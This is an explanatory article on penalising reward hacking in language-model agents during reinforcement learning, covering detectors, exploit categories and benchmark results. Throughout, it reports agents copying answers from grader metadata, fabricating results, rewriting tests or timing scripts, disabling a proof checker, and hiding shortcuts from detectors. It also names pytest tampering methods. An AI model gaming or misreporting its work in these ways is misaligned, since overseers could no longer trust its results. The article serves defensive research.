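# Detector-scored penalties against reward hacking in language-model agents

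## What a reward-hacking penalty is and what it is meant to stop

A reward-hacking penalty is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's training reward when a detector finds signs that the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. It is used in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It matters most for agents, which are language models that run commands, read and write files, and work through many steps before they hand in a result. This freedom gives agents many ways to get a high score, including some that don't involve solving the problem.

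For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks. The interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality in a task.

### From a task to a reward

To train an agent to fix a software bug, for example, developers give it a prompt (fix the bug so that the tests pass) and a sandbox, a closed-off computer where it can work. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, uses the output to edit again, and submits its work. One complete attempt is called a rollout. An automatic scorer then runs the tests and returns a number called the reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever the agent did in high-reward rollouts becomes more likely.

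As Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE*, an agent asked to fix a bug can pass the tests either by repairing the code or by deleting whichever test the bug causes to fail. Both rollouts get a reward of 1, and deleting a test is usually less work. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting how a task is scored, as the agent does when it deletes the test. Each particular way of doing this is called an exploit.

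The definition does not require that the agent meant to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, applies the same principle to evaluations: an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model understood that it was unintended. The same is true of training, because the update strengthens the behaviour either way. The problem is not limited to language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could do well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. Safety researchers worry that the behaviour may spread. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models went from simple hacks to complex ones, and in some cases to misaligned behaviour well outside the original task.

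Both Jiang and colleagues and Wong and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the developer DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. The agent attempts the same prompt several times (16 times in the experiments of Wong and colleagues), and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula for the resulting "advantage" of rollout i:

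A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes a rollout's behaviour more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the attempts score the same, the agent learns nothing from them. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, but two of those four deleted the test. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and every failing one gets −0.58. Training then reinforces the two hacks as much as the two real fixes, and makes the behaviour in the twelve honest failures less likely.

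### Subtracting a penalty

To treat the two kinds of pass differently, the developers need a detector, which is any rule, program or model that scores a rollout for reward hacking. Many papers call it a monitor. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, uses three: extra tests that the agent has no access to, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score another model's rollout), and a check for edits to the test file. Another option is an activation probe, a small classifier applied to the numbers that the agent's network computes while it writes.

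The detector's score then enters the reward. In the form that Jiang and colleagues use,

training reward = R − λψ

where R is the task reward, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the penalty weight. In the example above, a perfect detector with λ = 2 would leave the two real fixes at 1, put the two hacks at −1 and leave the failures at 0. The advantages become +2, −2 and 0. With λ = 0.5 the hacks would still score 0.5 and keep a positive advantage of about 0.9, so the agent would go on learning to delete tests even though the detector caught it every time.

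Developers already use a similar penalty outside the laboratory. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge model examined the coding submissions that passed their tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero reward. In the formula, this is a yes-or-no detector with λ = 1 and a reward of 1, so a detected hack receives the same reward as an honest failure.

Detectors make mistakes, and two rates describe them. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of hacking rollouts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest rollouts that it flags. If the detector returns a graded score, someone has to choose the threshold at which a rollout is flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. Wong and colleagues set theirs so that about 5% of honest examples in a validation set would cross it.

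In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the best detector that needed no extra run of the model caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common hacking is. Among 1,000 rollouts with 200 hacks, roughly the proportion in their test data, such a detector would flag 198 hacks and 8 honest rollouts. Among 1,000 rollouts with only 10 hacks, it would flag about 10 hacks and 10 honest rollouts, so about half the penalties would go to honest rollouts.

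Designers must also decide whether a failed attempt counts as a hack. An agent may delete one failing test and still earn no reward because another test catches the bug. Training should discourage the deletion anyway, so Jiang and colleagues train their detector to recognise attempts whether or not they succeed.

### Six kinds of exploit

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. It places 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in a sandbox with a command shell, a Python interpreter, file access and no network. There are four families of tasks, each with six steps: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Some steps stand alone, while others are chained, so later steps depend on earlier output. The system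 prompt does not mention evaluation or monitoring.

Each run gets two verdicts. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the expected output and passes or fails the submission. A detector then applies fixed rules to the log of every command, file read and file write to find exploits. A run can produce the correct output and still contain an exploit. In one episode, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found the grader's index in a metadata folder, copied the identifiers from there in two calls and passed. The detector flagged the run because its rules count any read of that folder as leakage.

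Thaman sorts exploits into six categories. Where one run triggers several, the category highest in this table becomes the primary one.

| Category | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Changes the code or state that decides the score | Rewriting the scoring script |
| Denial of evaluation | Disrupts the scoring to avoid a bad result | Crashing the grader or forcing a timeout |
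| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps and makes it look as if they happened | Writing a final report without the files it depends on |
| Leakage | Takes the answer from information beside the task | Copying from a metadata index |
| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a weak format check or a stand-in measure | Submitting a valid but nearly empty file |
| Special-casing | Fits the visible checks and nothing else | Hard-coding the answers to the public tests |

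Three exploits need different detectors because they leave very different evidence. Taking an answer from leaked metadata, which falls under leakage, usually leaves a file read in the log. Modifying the evaluator, which falls under tampering, leaves an altered file or setting. The third exploit, giving a final answer that the agent's own work does not support, has no category to itself. Most cases fall under sequence manipulation and some under proxy gaming. In one such run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small machine-learning model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never loaded the trained model, made up plausible figures and saved an empty file in the model's place. It is harder to write a rule for this case because the evidence is mostly that no training took place.

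Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. The samples are small enough that the models with no observed exploits could have true rates of up to 1.3%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but was then trained mainly on worked examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause of hacking, but the evidence is only observational because, as Thaman acknowledges, the two models differ in all their training after pretraining.

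Sequence manipulation made up 31% of exploits and leakage 24%. A chart caption in the same paper lists tampering second, at 19%, but the leakage figure fits better because, according to both passages, the top two categories make up over half of exploits. Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, which typically treated the shortcut as a sensible way to be efficient.

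These counts are only as reliable as the log rules, which are themselves a detector. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three honest ones, all borderline cases of listing a directory. Thaman calls this a false-positive rate of 6%, but it is the share of flags that were wrong. The share of honest runs flagged must be much smaller, because the rules flag so few runs. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but that result would not be surprising even if the rules missed an exploit in several percent of such runs, which is as large as many of the reported rates. Thaman treats the reported rates as lower bounds.

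All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have surpassed them, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The rates also depend on the setting. Thaman found lower rates in a hardened environment and higher ones on harder tasks. The exploit categories will probably stay useful longer than the rates. The benchmark counts exploits in finished models, without training them or penalizing exploits during the test, so it cannot show how an agent responds once training penalizes an exploit.

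### What a penalised agent can do

Once a penalty is in place, the agent can stop hacking, evade the detector, or switch to an exploit that isn't penalized. The number of detected hacks falls in all three cases, so the drop is weak evidence that the penalty worked.

Penalties can lead agents to solve tasks honestly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, a flat penalty for detected hacking pushed the hacking rate of a 7-billion-parameter model below 20%, while its success at the real task recovered and kept improving. That penalty relied on some access to the true reward or to whether a rollout was a hack, which most developers don't have. Jiang and colleagues used a learned detector instead. Without a penalty, 82–91% of their agent's passing solutions were cheats. With strong penalties, the share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.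 The unpenalised figures are probably partly due to prompts written to elicit cheating, but an agent that had only learned to hide its shortcuts from the detector would not have produced the rise in honest passes.

In detector evasion, the agent keeps the exploit but changes something else to lower the detector's score. This happened in the same experiments when Jiang and colleagues used a classifier of word frequencies as the detector. Cheating came back, reaching 46% of passing training rollouts by step 240. Most of the shortcuts now had no comments in the code, and the classifier gave nearly all of them low scores. A separate activation probe that was not used in the penalty still flagged 96% of them.

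In the remaining case, the agent actually gives up the penalised exploit but switches to one the detector doesn't cover. Suppose a detector checks only for changes to the submission checker in the machine-learning task above. An agent that used to edit the checker can leave it alone and invent its accuracy figures instead. The detector's score ψ is then correctly zero, so the agent still receives the full reward R, however large λ is.

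## Detecting answers taken from leaked metadata

A fixed rule is well suited to detecting leaked answers because an agent must open a file to copy from it, and a sandbox can record that. Developers list the files and records that an agent has no legitimate reason to use, such as answer keys, the grader's own indexes and saved results from earlier runs. The sandbox logs every file the agent reads, and a program compares the log with the list when the rollout ends. Any match sets the detector's score ψ to 1, which triggers the penalty.

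The log has to record the files opened as well as the commands run, because one recursive search can open hundreds of files without naming any of them. Thaman's log does this, and it also includes attempts to reach forbidden paths. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning engineering, logs failed attempts too. In its stricter settings, the agent cannot read the test data during training, and the benchmark logs a permission error each time the agent tries to. The benchmark combines the file-access log with two other kinds of evidence: changes to the evaluator's code, and a gap between the score the agent reports and a trusted score. If the two scores disagree but there is no evidence of leakage or tampering, it labels the run inconclusive.

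### The log-forensics case

The o3 episode from Thaman's benchmark, in which the agent copied identifiers from the grader's index, illustrates the rule. The task gives the agent a time window and some error codes, and the agent must list the matching trace identifiers (labels that link the log entries for one request). The grader accepts a list that includes the required identifiers and few extras.

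An agent that solves the task honestly uses about eight tool calls to parse the log with a short Python program, filter the entries, remove duplicates and write the result. o3 used only two. It listed the task folder, noticed the index, which the task description never mentioned, and copied from it.

Checking the file log could distinguish this run from an honest one, but checking only the answer could not. When Thaman removed the folder from the sandbox, the same agent did the task honestly.

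Thaman's paper gives two versions of the rule. In the worked example, any read of the metadata folder counts as leakage. In an appendix, the rule applies only in the condition with reduced file access, where there is no metadata folder to read. The first version probably produced the reported flags. Anyone who reuses the rule should settle which version applies before attaching a penalty to it.

### Seeing, reading and using

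A detector can confuse three events: the agent learns that a file exists, the agent reads it, and the agent's answer depends on its contents. The agent can learn that a file exists from a directory listing alone, while reading the file leaves an entry in the log. Developers want to stop the third event, which a detector has to infer from the log and the answer together.

Thaman's manual audit of 50 flags found three wrong ones, all for leakage. In each case, the agent had listed a directory and not followed it up. The rules have an exception for harmless listings, but it evidently did not cover these. Leakage made up 24% of the benchmark's exploits overall. If it had the same share of the audited flags, about 12 were for leakage, and roughly a quarter of those were wrong. This is only a rough guess because there were so few runs. Thaman does not report how many of the correctly flagged runs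 opened the metadata and then did the work anyway.

Searching for suspicious text can be much less accurate. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, scans the files, model calls and event logs that its agents can see for strings that might indicate a leak. The scan produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and a human reader found no real leaks among them. Some hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had invented. The developers had tuned the scan to be oversensitive because a person would check each hit. If the same scan had triggered penalties in training without human review, all 348 hits would have led to mistaken penalties.

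Agents sometimes read information without using it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) plants false secrets to mislead agents that attack computer systems. One attacking agent, ARTEX, obtained a planted value in 55 of 110 valid runs. In 18 of those 55 runs, the value appeared only in raw tool output and ARTEX never recorded it. In another 7, ARTEX recorded the value but questioned it, and in the remaining 30 it reported the value as genuine. A rule that treated every exposure as use would therefore have been wrong in at least 18 of the 55 runs, though these proportions may not carry over from attacks to training tasks.

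A final answer that matches leaked text may not have come from it. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to find the years in which an author worked as a probation officer. The agent suspected that the question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found a dataset record with the answer. Its final answer matched the record, but it had already found the same years in independent sources, so the leak probably didn't change what it submitted. A developer may still want to discourage such searches for a benchmark's answers.

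### Testing whether the agent used the leak

One way to test whether an agent used leaked answers is to score its work again on data where the leak doesn't help. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents tables of synthetic data and asked them to build predictors. The agents could see the answers to the public test set, but their instructions allowed them to use those answers only through the evaluator. In one of the three tasks the labels were coin flips, so no honest predictor could beat 50% except by luck. Agents often read the labels anyway. The LLM judges had instructions not to count reading the labels as hacking in itself if the submitted solution did not use the leaked information and did no better than chance on hidden data.

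By that standard, the judges classified 16.3% of coin-flip runs as hacking. Among runs scored by accuracy, those labeled hacking lost a median of 25 percentage points on the hidden data, against half a point for the rest. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so the gap shows that their labels are coherent but does not independently confirm them. It was also hard to judge whether an agent had used the leaked labels. The two judges flagged 11.7% and 21.0% of the coin-flip runs, and they agreed less on this task than on the other two. Some agents had used the labels to choose between candidate models, which counts as using the leak even though no label appears in the submission.

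The log-forensics task has no second dataset on which a copied list would fail, so developers could instead add a false entry to the metadata index, such as a long random identifier that appears nowhere in the service log. An agent that copies the whole index will include this identifier in its answer, which it would have no way to produce by filtering the log. Finding the identifier in an answer is therefore strong evidence of copying, regardless of what the agent writes in its reasoning.

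The proportion of false entries in the index also matters. The grader allows a few extra identifiers, so a copied answer with one false entry may still pass, and the penalty has to discourage copying. If most of the index is false, a copied answer fails the task and earns nothing even without a penalty. In either case, an answer without false entries doesn't prove that the agent ignored the index, because it may have checked the entries against the log and removed the false ones.

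Other published designs come close to this test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) borrows canary tokens from computer security. These are hidden random values that an honest solver has no reason to encounter, so an agent that reproduces one has accessed something it shouldn't have, and its score can no longer be trusted. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses a canary from Wahi that puts the false value in the answer key, making a task's reference answer deliberately wrong. An agent that reasons normally should fail such a task, so a pass prompts a check for access to hidden labels.

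A pass on a canary item suggests cheating but doesn't prove it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that coincidence, an ambiguous task or an unrelated scoring bug can also produce a pass, and that a selective exploit may never touch the canary. Agents can also recognize planted items. In 10 of its runs, ARTEX called some item a decoy or trap in its report, but in 5 of those it still reported another planted value as genuine. In one case, it worked out from a failed login that a leaked password was a decoy, then reported a planted key from the same file.

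### Leaks in version history and on the web

Metadata folders are an easy example of leakage because nobody needs them to do the task, but many other sources of leaked answers have ordinary uses. A software project usually comes with its Git history, a record of changes to the code. If that history includes the commit that fixed the bug in the task, an agent can look up the solution. Built and installed copies of the project can also contain code that the task asks the agent to write.

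In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems while training agents on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. When given a bug in the web framework Django, an agent used Git to display the commit that fixed it, edited the target function accordingly and checked the result. On CodeWorld, a set of tasks that involve adding features across several files, an agent copied the missing implementation from a build folder.

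In one early training run, agents recovered existing solutions this way in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. By these figures, a rollout with leakage was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one without. Some of that difference could be because easier tasks happened to have more leaks. But honest attempts rarely succeeded on these tasks. In an initial screening with eight attempts per task, a model failed every attempt on about 83% of the usable tasks. Training on such rewards would teach the agent to search for existing solutions. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified.

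A rule based on file paths works poorly for a project's history, because programmers also read that history to learn when a bug appeared or why someone wrote a line a certain way. The same command can show either an old change or the fix. To distinguish ordinary research from a leaked answer, a detector would have to inspect the command's output, for instance by comparing it with the reference solution.

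Web search raises the same problem on a larger scale. Pang and colleagues examined agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agents came across answers in dataset records, logs of earlier evaluations, other agents' published rollouts, research papers and discussions of errors in the benchmark. Their detector first uses text patterns to find searches and page requests aimed at benchmark material. An LLM judge then checks whether the returned content closely matches the original question, which excludes pages that merely share a keyword. A rollout counts as leakage only if it triggers both checks.

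They then blocked known hosting sites, filtered benchmark names out of searches and results, and restricted access to local files. The table shows percent accuracy before and after these safeguards.

| Agent | Rollouts with leakage | Those questions, before | Those questions, after | All questions, before | All questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
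| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |

Agents-A1 lost about half its accuracy on the affected questions, while Apodex-mini lost very little. Every agent could still answer many of the questions without the leak, so a leakage flag is poor evidence that the agent needed the leaked answer. The caption to the original figures describes the leakage rate as the share of rollouts that attempted to access benchmark material. This is looser than the two-signal test, so some flagged agents may have read nothing useful.

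Pang and colleagues also have a competitive interest. Their own 9-billion-parameter agent scores 61.6%, which beats Agents-A1 only after the safeguards, and they give no leakage rate for it. All these figures measure finished agents, and none come from training with a penalty.

### What the detector cannot see

The list of forbidden sources includes only those its writers anticipated. An agent that finds the answer elsewhere produces a log with no matches, just as an honest agent does. Thaman's sandbox has no network connection, so his rules did not need to cover the web.

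Answers can also come from the model's own weights. Pang and colleagues asked models BrowseComp questions without giving them access to the web or local files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them directly, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of open-weight models built on a smaller Qwen model. GPT-5.5 may have seen the benchmark's answers in training, or it may just have broad knowledge. A file log cannot distinguish these cases because the agent opens no files in either. An agent that already has a candidate answer may use its searches only to confirm it, and the rollout will look like ordinary research.

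Answers can also leak to an agent through outputs it is supposed to read. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, found answers in the messages from its validation program and in the task descriptions. In an earlier version of the experiment, an ordinary verbose error message had helped agents about as much as the new format under study, which would have reversed the main conclusion. Tracing this result exposed the leaks. The remedy was to list the validator's correct values, along with recognisable paraphrases, and scan every task field visible to the model for them. An agent does nothing wrong by reading its instructions and error messages, so this scan should be part of checking the task before training begins.

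### Penalising the read or penalising the use

Suppose that 16 rollouts attempt the log-forensics task. Four copy the index. Four open it, but work out the answer from the log. Four never open it and succeed, and the last four never open it and fail. The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a failure, and the penalty weight λ is 2. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Rollouts | Penalty for reading | Penalty for using |
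|---|---|---|
| Copied the index | −0.90 | −1.51 |
| Opened it, did the work | −0.90 | +0.90 |
| Never opened it, succeeded | +1.51 | +0.90 |
| Never opened it, failed | +0.30 | −0.30 |

Under the penalty for reading, training discourages the four honest rollouts that opened the index exactly as much as the rollouts that copied the answer. It even makes the behaviour in the failed rollouts more likely, because a rollout that fails without opening the index gets a higher reward than one that opens it and succeeds. False positives harm training in other ways too, but this harm results from the choice of rule and occurs even when the log is perfectly accurate.

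Agents doing this kind of work often explore files without intending to cheat. Thaman reconstructs typical reasoning in which the agent sees a metadata folder beside the logs, guesses that it holds an index or some summaries, and opens it because that should be quicker than scanning hundreds of megabytes. An engineer new to the job might do the same. The benchmark's system prompt includes an instruction to complete the task but no rule against opening the folder. If developers penalise the read without telling the agent which files are off limits, it has to infer the limits from its rewards. It could learn to avoid only that folder, or to open fewer unfamiliar files in general, which would make it worse at tasks that depend on a file nobody mentioned.

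A penalty for use still allows the agent to look around and to check its own answer against the index, which may leave no trace in what it submits. Use is also harder to judge than access. The opening of a file is recorded, but the judges in *BAITBENCH* disagreed about use even when they could see the hidden scores. The penalty also gives the agent some reason to disguise a copied answer as its own work.

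Penalising the read makes most sense when the file has no legitimate use and the prompt says it is off limits, since opening it breaks an instruction. For version history or the open web, which agents often need, it is better to penalise using the leaked content in the answer, although the evidence for this is weaker. Developers can also give the two behaviours different detector scores. If a read alone counts as ψ = 0.2 and a planted false value in the answer as ψ = 1, then with λ = 2 an honest success that opened the index keeps a reward of 0.6, well above a failure, while a copied answer that passes the grader falls to −1.

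## Detecting changes to the evaluator, and whether to penalise or prevent them

An agent that changes the evaluator usually leaves an altered file, which a program can detect without judging the agent's intent. Thaman reconstructs a typical case from patterns in the benchmark's runs. The agent has to make a matrix-multiplication program four times faster. It edits the timing script, cutting the number of timed repetitions from 10 to 2 and adding 50 milliseconds to the original program's time. The script then reports a 5.1-fold speedup, nearly all of it due to these edits.

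To detect changes to the evaluator, developers list the files that decide the score, such as the tests, the scoring script and its settings. Before and after the rollout, a program computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if any byte of the file changes. If a file's hash has changed, a line-by-line comparison with a stored copy shows what the agent changed. The hashes and stored copies have to be outside the sandbox, or the agent could alter them too. Thaman's rules count a change to a protected file as tampering, and any write to the task folder as attempted tampering.

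### What each check detects

Comparing files before and after the rollout finds only the changes that remain at the end, so it misses an agent that edits a test, collects a passing result and restores the original. An agent can also leave the protected files alone and change something they depend on. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) traces such changes in a collection of agent runs. Some agents modified installed software packages, changed where the system looks for programs, or added code that runs whenever Python loads a module. To find these changes, the sandbox has to log writes and settings while the agent works.

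Other changes take effect only when the scorer runs the submission. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) covers three such methods against pytest, a common Python testing tool. The submitted code can end the program with an exit code that signals success. It can return an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with. The submission can also include a conftest file, which pytest loads automatically and which can change the results. A program can search the submission for all three methods.

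The remaining check is to score the submission again with a clean copy of the evaluator that the agent cannot access. If the two scores differ, something is wrong with the reported score, whichever method the agent used.

| Check | Changes it detects | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare protected files before and after | Edits still in place at the end | Edits the agent reverses, and changes to unlisted files |
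| Log writes and settings during the run | Temporary edits and altered packages | Changes that happen only during scoring |
| Search the submission for known methods | Forced exit codes, always-equal objects, conftest files | Methods missing from the list |
| Score again with a clean evaluator | Any change that raised only the reported score | Failed attempts, and submissions that fool the clean copy too |

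An invalid submission can pass even a clean copy of the evaluator. Zheng and colleagues describe a run where an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof. The agent submitted a file with a setting that turned the kernel check off. A separate, untouched evaluator rebuilt the project from scratch, applied the submitted file as instructed, and gave the invalid proof full marks. No protected file had changed, and scoring the submission again by the same procedure would have given the same result.

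The checks are more reliable in combination. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* confirms a hack only if the search finds a known method in the code, the ordinary evaluator passes the submission and the strict one fails it. The paper notes that a known method may not have caused the pass, because the code may never run or the solution may be correct anyway. A submission can also fail the strict evaluator for reasons unrelated to tampering. Penalising only confirmed hacks should produce few false positives, but it would miss any new method, and any tampering by an agent that also solved the task.

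All of these checks use records from the sandbox and the scorer, which show more than the agent's own transcript. Zheng and colleagues tested a detector with access to such records on 144 runs. It withheld a verdict on 18 and judged 96% of the other 126 correctly. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time.

### Failed attempts and legitimate edits

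A changed file may have had no effect on the score. In the Lean run, the agent had also tried to edit a stored build of the project and given up, and that edit never reached the evaluator. Many attempts in the same collection relied on a weakness that the evaluator didn't have.

A penalty should still cover failed attempts, because they can develop into successful ones during training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models write access to the function that ran the tests on their programs, without telling them to use it. For about the first ten training steps, many rollouts rewrote the function, but most added checks that their own solutions failed. This earned little reward, so the models went back to trying to solve the problems, but they seldom succeeded because the problems were of medium and high difficulty. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting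 the function and replaced its checks with print statements that could not fail.

A detector that flagged only successful tampering would have found little in the first ten steps, although attempts were already common. Attempts dropped after step 10, but the models had not given up tampering for good. Wu and Tang found the same pattern in five repetitions for each model. When they made the problems easier, one model kept solving them honestly, while the other still went back to tampering.

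Legitimate edits to tests are a bigger source of false positives. A programmer who fixes a bug normally adds a test for it, and one who changes how a function works has to update the tests that call it. Developers train agents to do a lot of this work. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent on about 1,500 synthetic tasks. In the last batch, 24% of the tasks were requests for new features and 17% were refactors, which reorganise existing code. Both often require changes to tests. A detector that flagged every changed test file would penalise good work on such tasks, and the agent could learn to stop writing tests.

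*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, separates changes to the evaluation harness (the program that runs the tests and its environment) from changes to the material that defines a correct result, such as tests, expected outputs, and markers that make the harness skip a test. An agent fixing an ordinary bug has almost no reason to edit the harness, so a changed harness file is strong evidence of tampering, while a changed test is much weaker evidence. In one of the paper's examples, an agent working on Django acknowledged an instruction not to modify the tests, then created a new test file to reproduce the bug. Many programmers would consider this good practice, but the paper lists it under tampering, with the caveat that it matters if the file stays in the workspace or affects the evaluation.

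Developers can separate helpful test edits from harmful ones by also running the agent's code against the original tests. If the code passes them, its success doesn't depend on the edit. If it fails, the agent may have weakened a test, or the task may have required behaviour that the old test forbids. Developers can tell which only by running tests written for the new behaviour. Kim and colleagues generate such tests for each task and hide them until the agent has finished.

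Comparing reported and trusted scores also produces false positives. *RewardHackingAgents* includes a control agent that makes no changes, yet in the unprotected setting its two scores disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with one language model and 4 of 120 with another. Penalising disagreement alone would have affected 3–6% of these runs. The benchmark also requires evidence of tampering or leakage, and by that standard it had no false positives. This is a weak test of the detector, however, because the control agent makes no edits, so the test can't show whether the detector would wrongly flag legitimate ones.

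### A penalty where every exploit edits a file

*Countdown-Code* offers the most favourable published case for penalising tampering. Its task is based on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model receives one file containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another containing the test. The model returns edited versions of both.

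The agent can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the numbers or the target in the first file. Either way, the test passes but the original puzzle remains unsolved. A hidden check against the original numbers and target provides the true reward. The researchers can therefore measure hacking exactly, by counting the rollouts that pass the test but fail the hidden check.

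When the researchers trained eight models on this game directly, only two learned to hack. One of them, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, hacked in about 60% of its final attempts, always by changing the target. The others improved at the game itself. The researchers also trained models that had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions were hacks. After this fine-tuning, most of the larger models learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had not hacked before, reached a hacking rate of 96.3%, almost always by rewriting the test. Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed near zero.

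The researchers then used that Qwen model to compare ways of stopping the behaviour. Under the flat penalty, an honest solution got a reward of 1, a failed test got 0, and a hack got 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In two other runs, they added an instruction to the prompt not to modify the test, worded more strictly in one than in the other. In another, they used inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model during training to use the loophole and removing that instruction afterwards, so that the model associates hacking with the instruction. In the last run, they removed the hacks from the worked solutions before fine-tuning and used no penalty.

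| Intervention | Hacking rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | Below 20%, and lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Milder instruction | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Settled near 0.40 |
| Stricter instruction | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% in training, almost none afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |
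| Hacks removed before fine-tuning | Near zero throughout | About 0.78, the highest |

The stricter instruction would have looked successful by hacking rate alone, but it produced a model that solved nothing. Penalties did much better at getting the model to solve tasks without hacking. Removing hacks from the training examples beforehand did better still, but it requires a reliable way to identify them and doesn't help when a model discovers an exploit by itself during reinforcement learning.

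The researchers also tested the penalised models on ordinary programming problems, where the usual cheat was to write code that returned the expected answers for the visible tests without solving the general problem. A language model judged which solutions did this. As the penalty increased, the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the harder LeetCodeDataset. Penalising one exploit in an arithmetic game was therefore associated with less use of a different exploit in programming tasks, though the HumanEval rate remained above the original Qwen model's 0.03.

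The game suits a penalty unusually well because an incorrect solution can pass the test only if the model has changed one of the two files. A detector that finds those changes covers every exploit, so a penalised model cannot switch to an unmonitored one. Few real tasks are like this, and many allow exploits that leave the evaluator untouched. The exploits are also easier to detect because the model makes only one response, so it cannot hide a change across many steps or restore a file before the end.

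The paper argues that a simple file comparison would be enough to trigger the penalty, but the researchers calculated the penalty behind its results from the true reward. The two methods would usually agree, but a file comparison would flag a model that solves the puzzle and also rewrites the test, whereas a penalty based on the true reward would not apply. The comparison would also need to allow for the answer, which the model has to write into the same file as the numbers and the target. If it flagged any difference in the text of the test file, it would penalise a model that had only changed the spacing while copying the file out.

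### Preventing the change instead

If developers know which files determine the score well enough to monitor them, they can usually protect them by making them read-only, or by ignoring the agent's copies and scoring the work with clean ones. Tampering then earns nothing, so there seems to be no need for a detector or a penalty. Wu and Tang, who propose a penalty, concede that restricting an agent's permissions is generally simpler. They deliberately left the evaluator open to study how hacking develops. *Countdown-Code* recommends read-only tests, along with monitoring and penalties.

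*RewardHackingAgents* measured how well such locks work. Its agents edit and run code for three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and classifying sentences by sentiment. One kind of lock scores each run with clean evaluation code from outside the workspace, and the other blocks access to the test data during training. The researchers ran a scripted attack that tried both tampering and leakage, 120 times in each setting for each of two language models.

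| Setting | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No locks | 100% | 100% |
| Clean evaluator only | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked only | 100% | 0% |
| Both locks | 0% | 0% |

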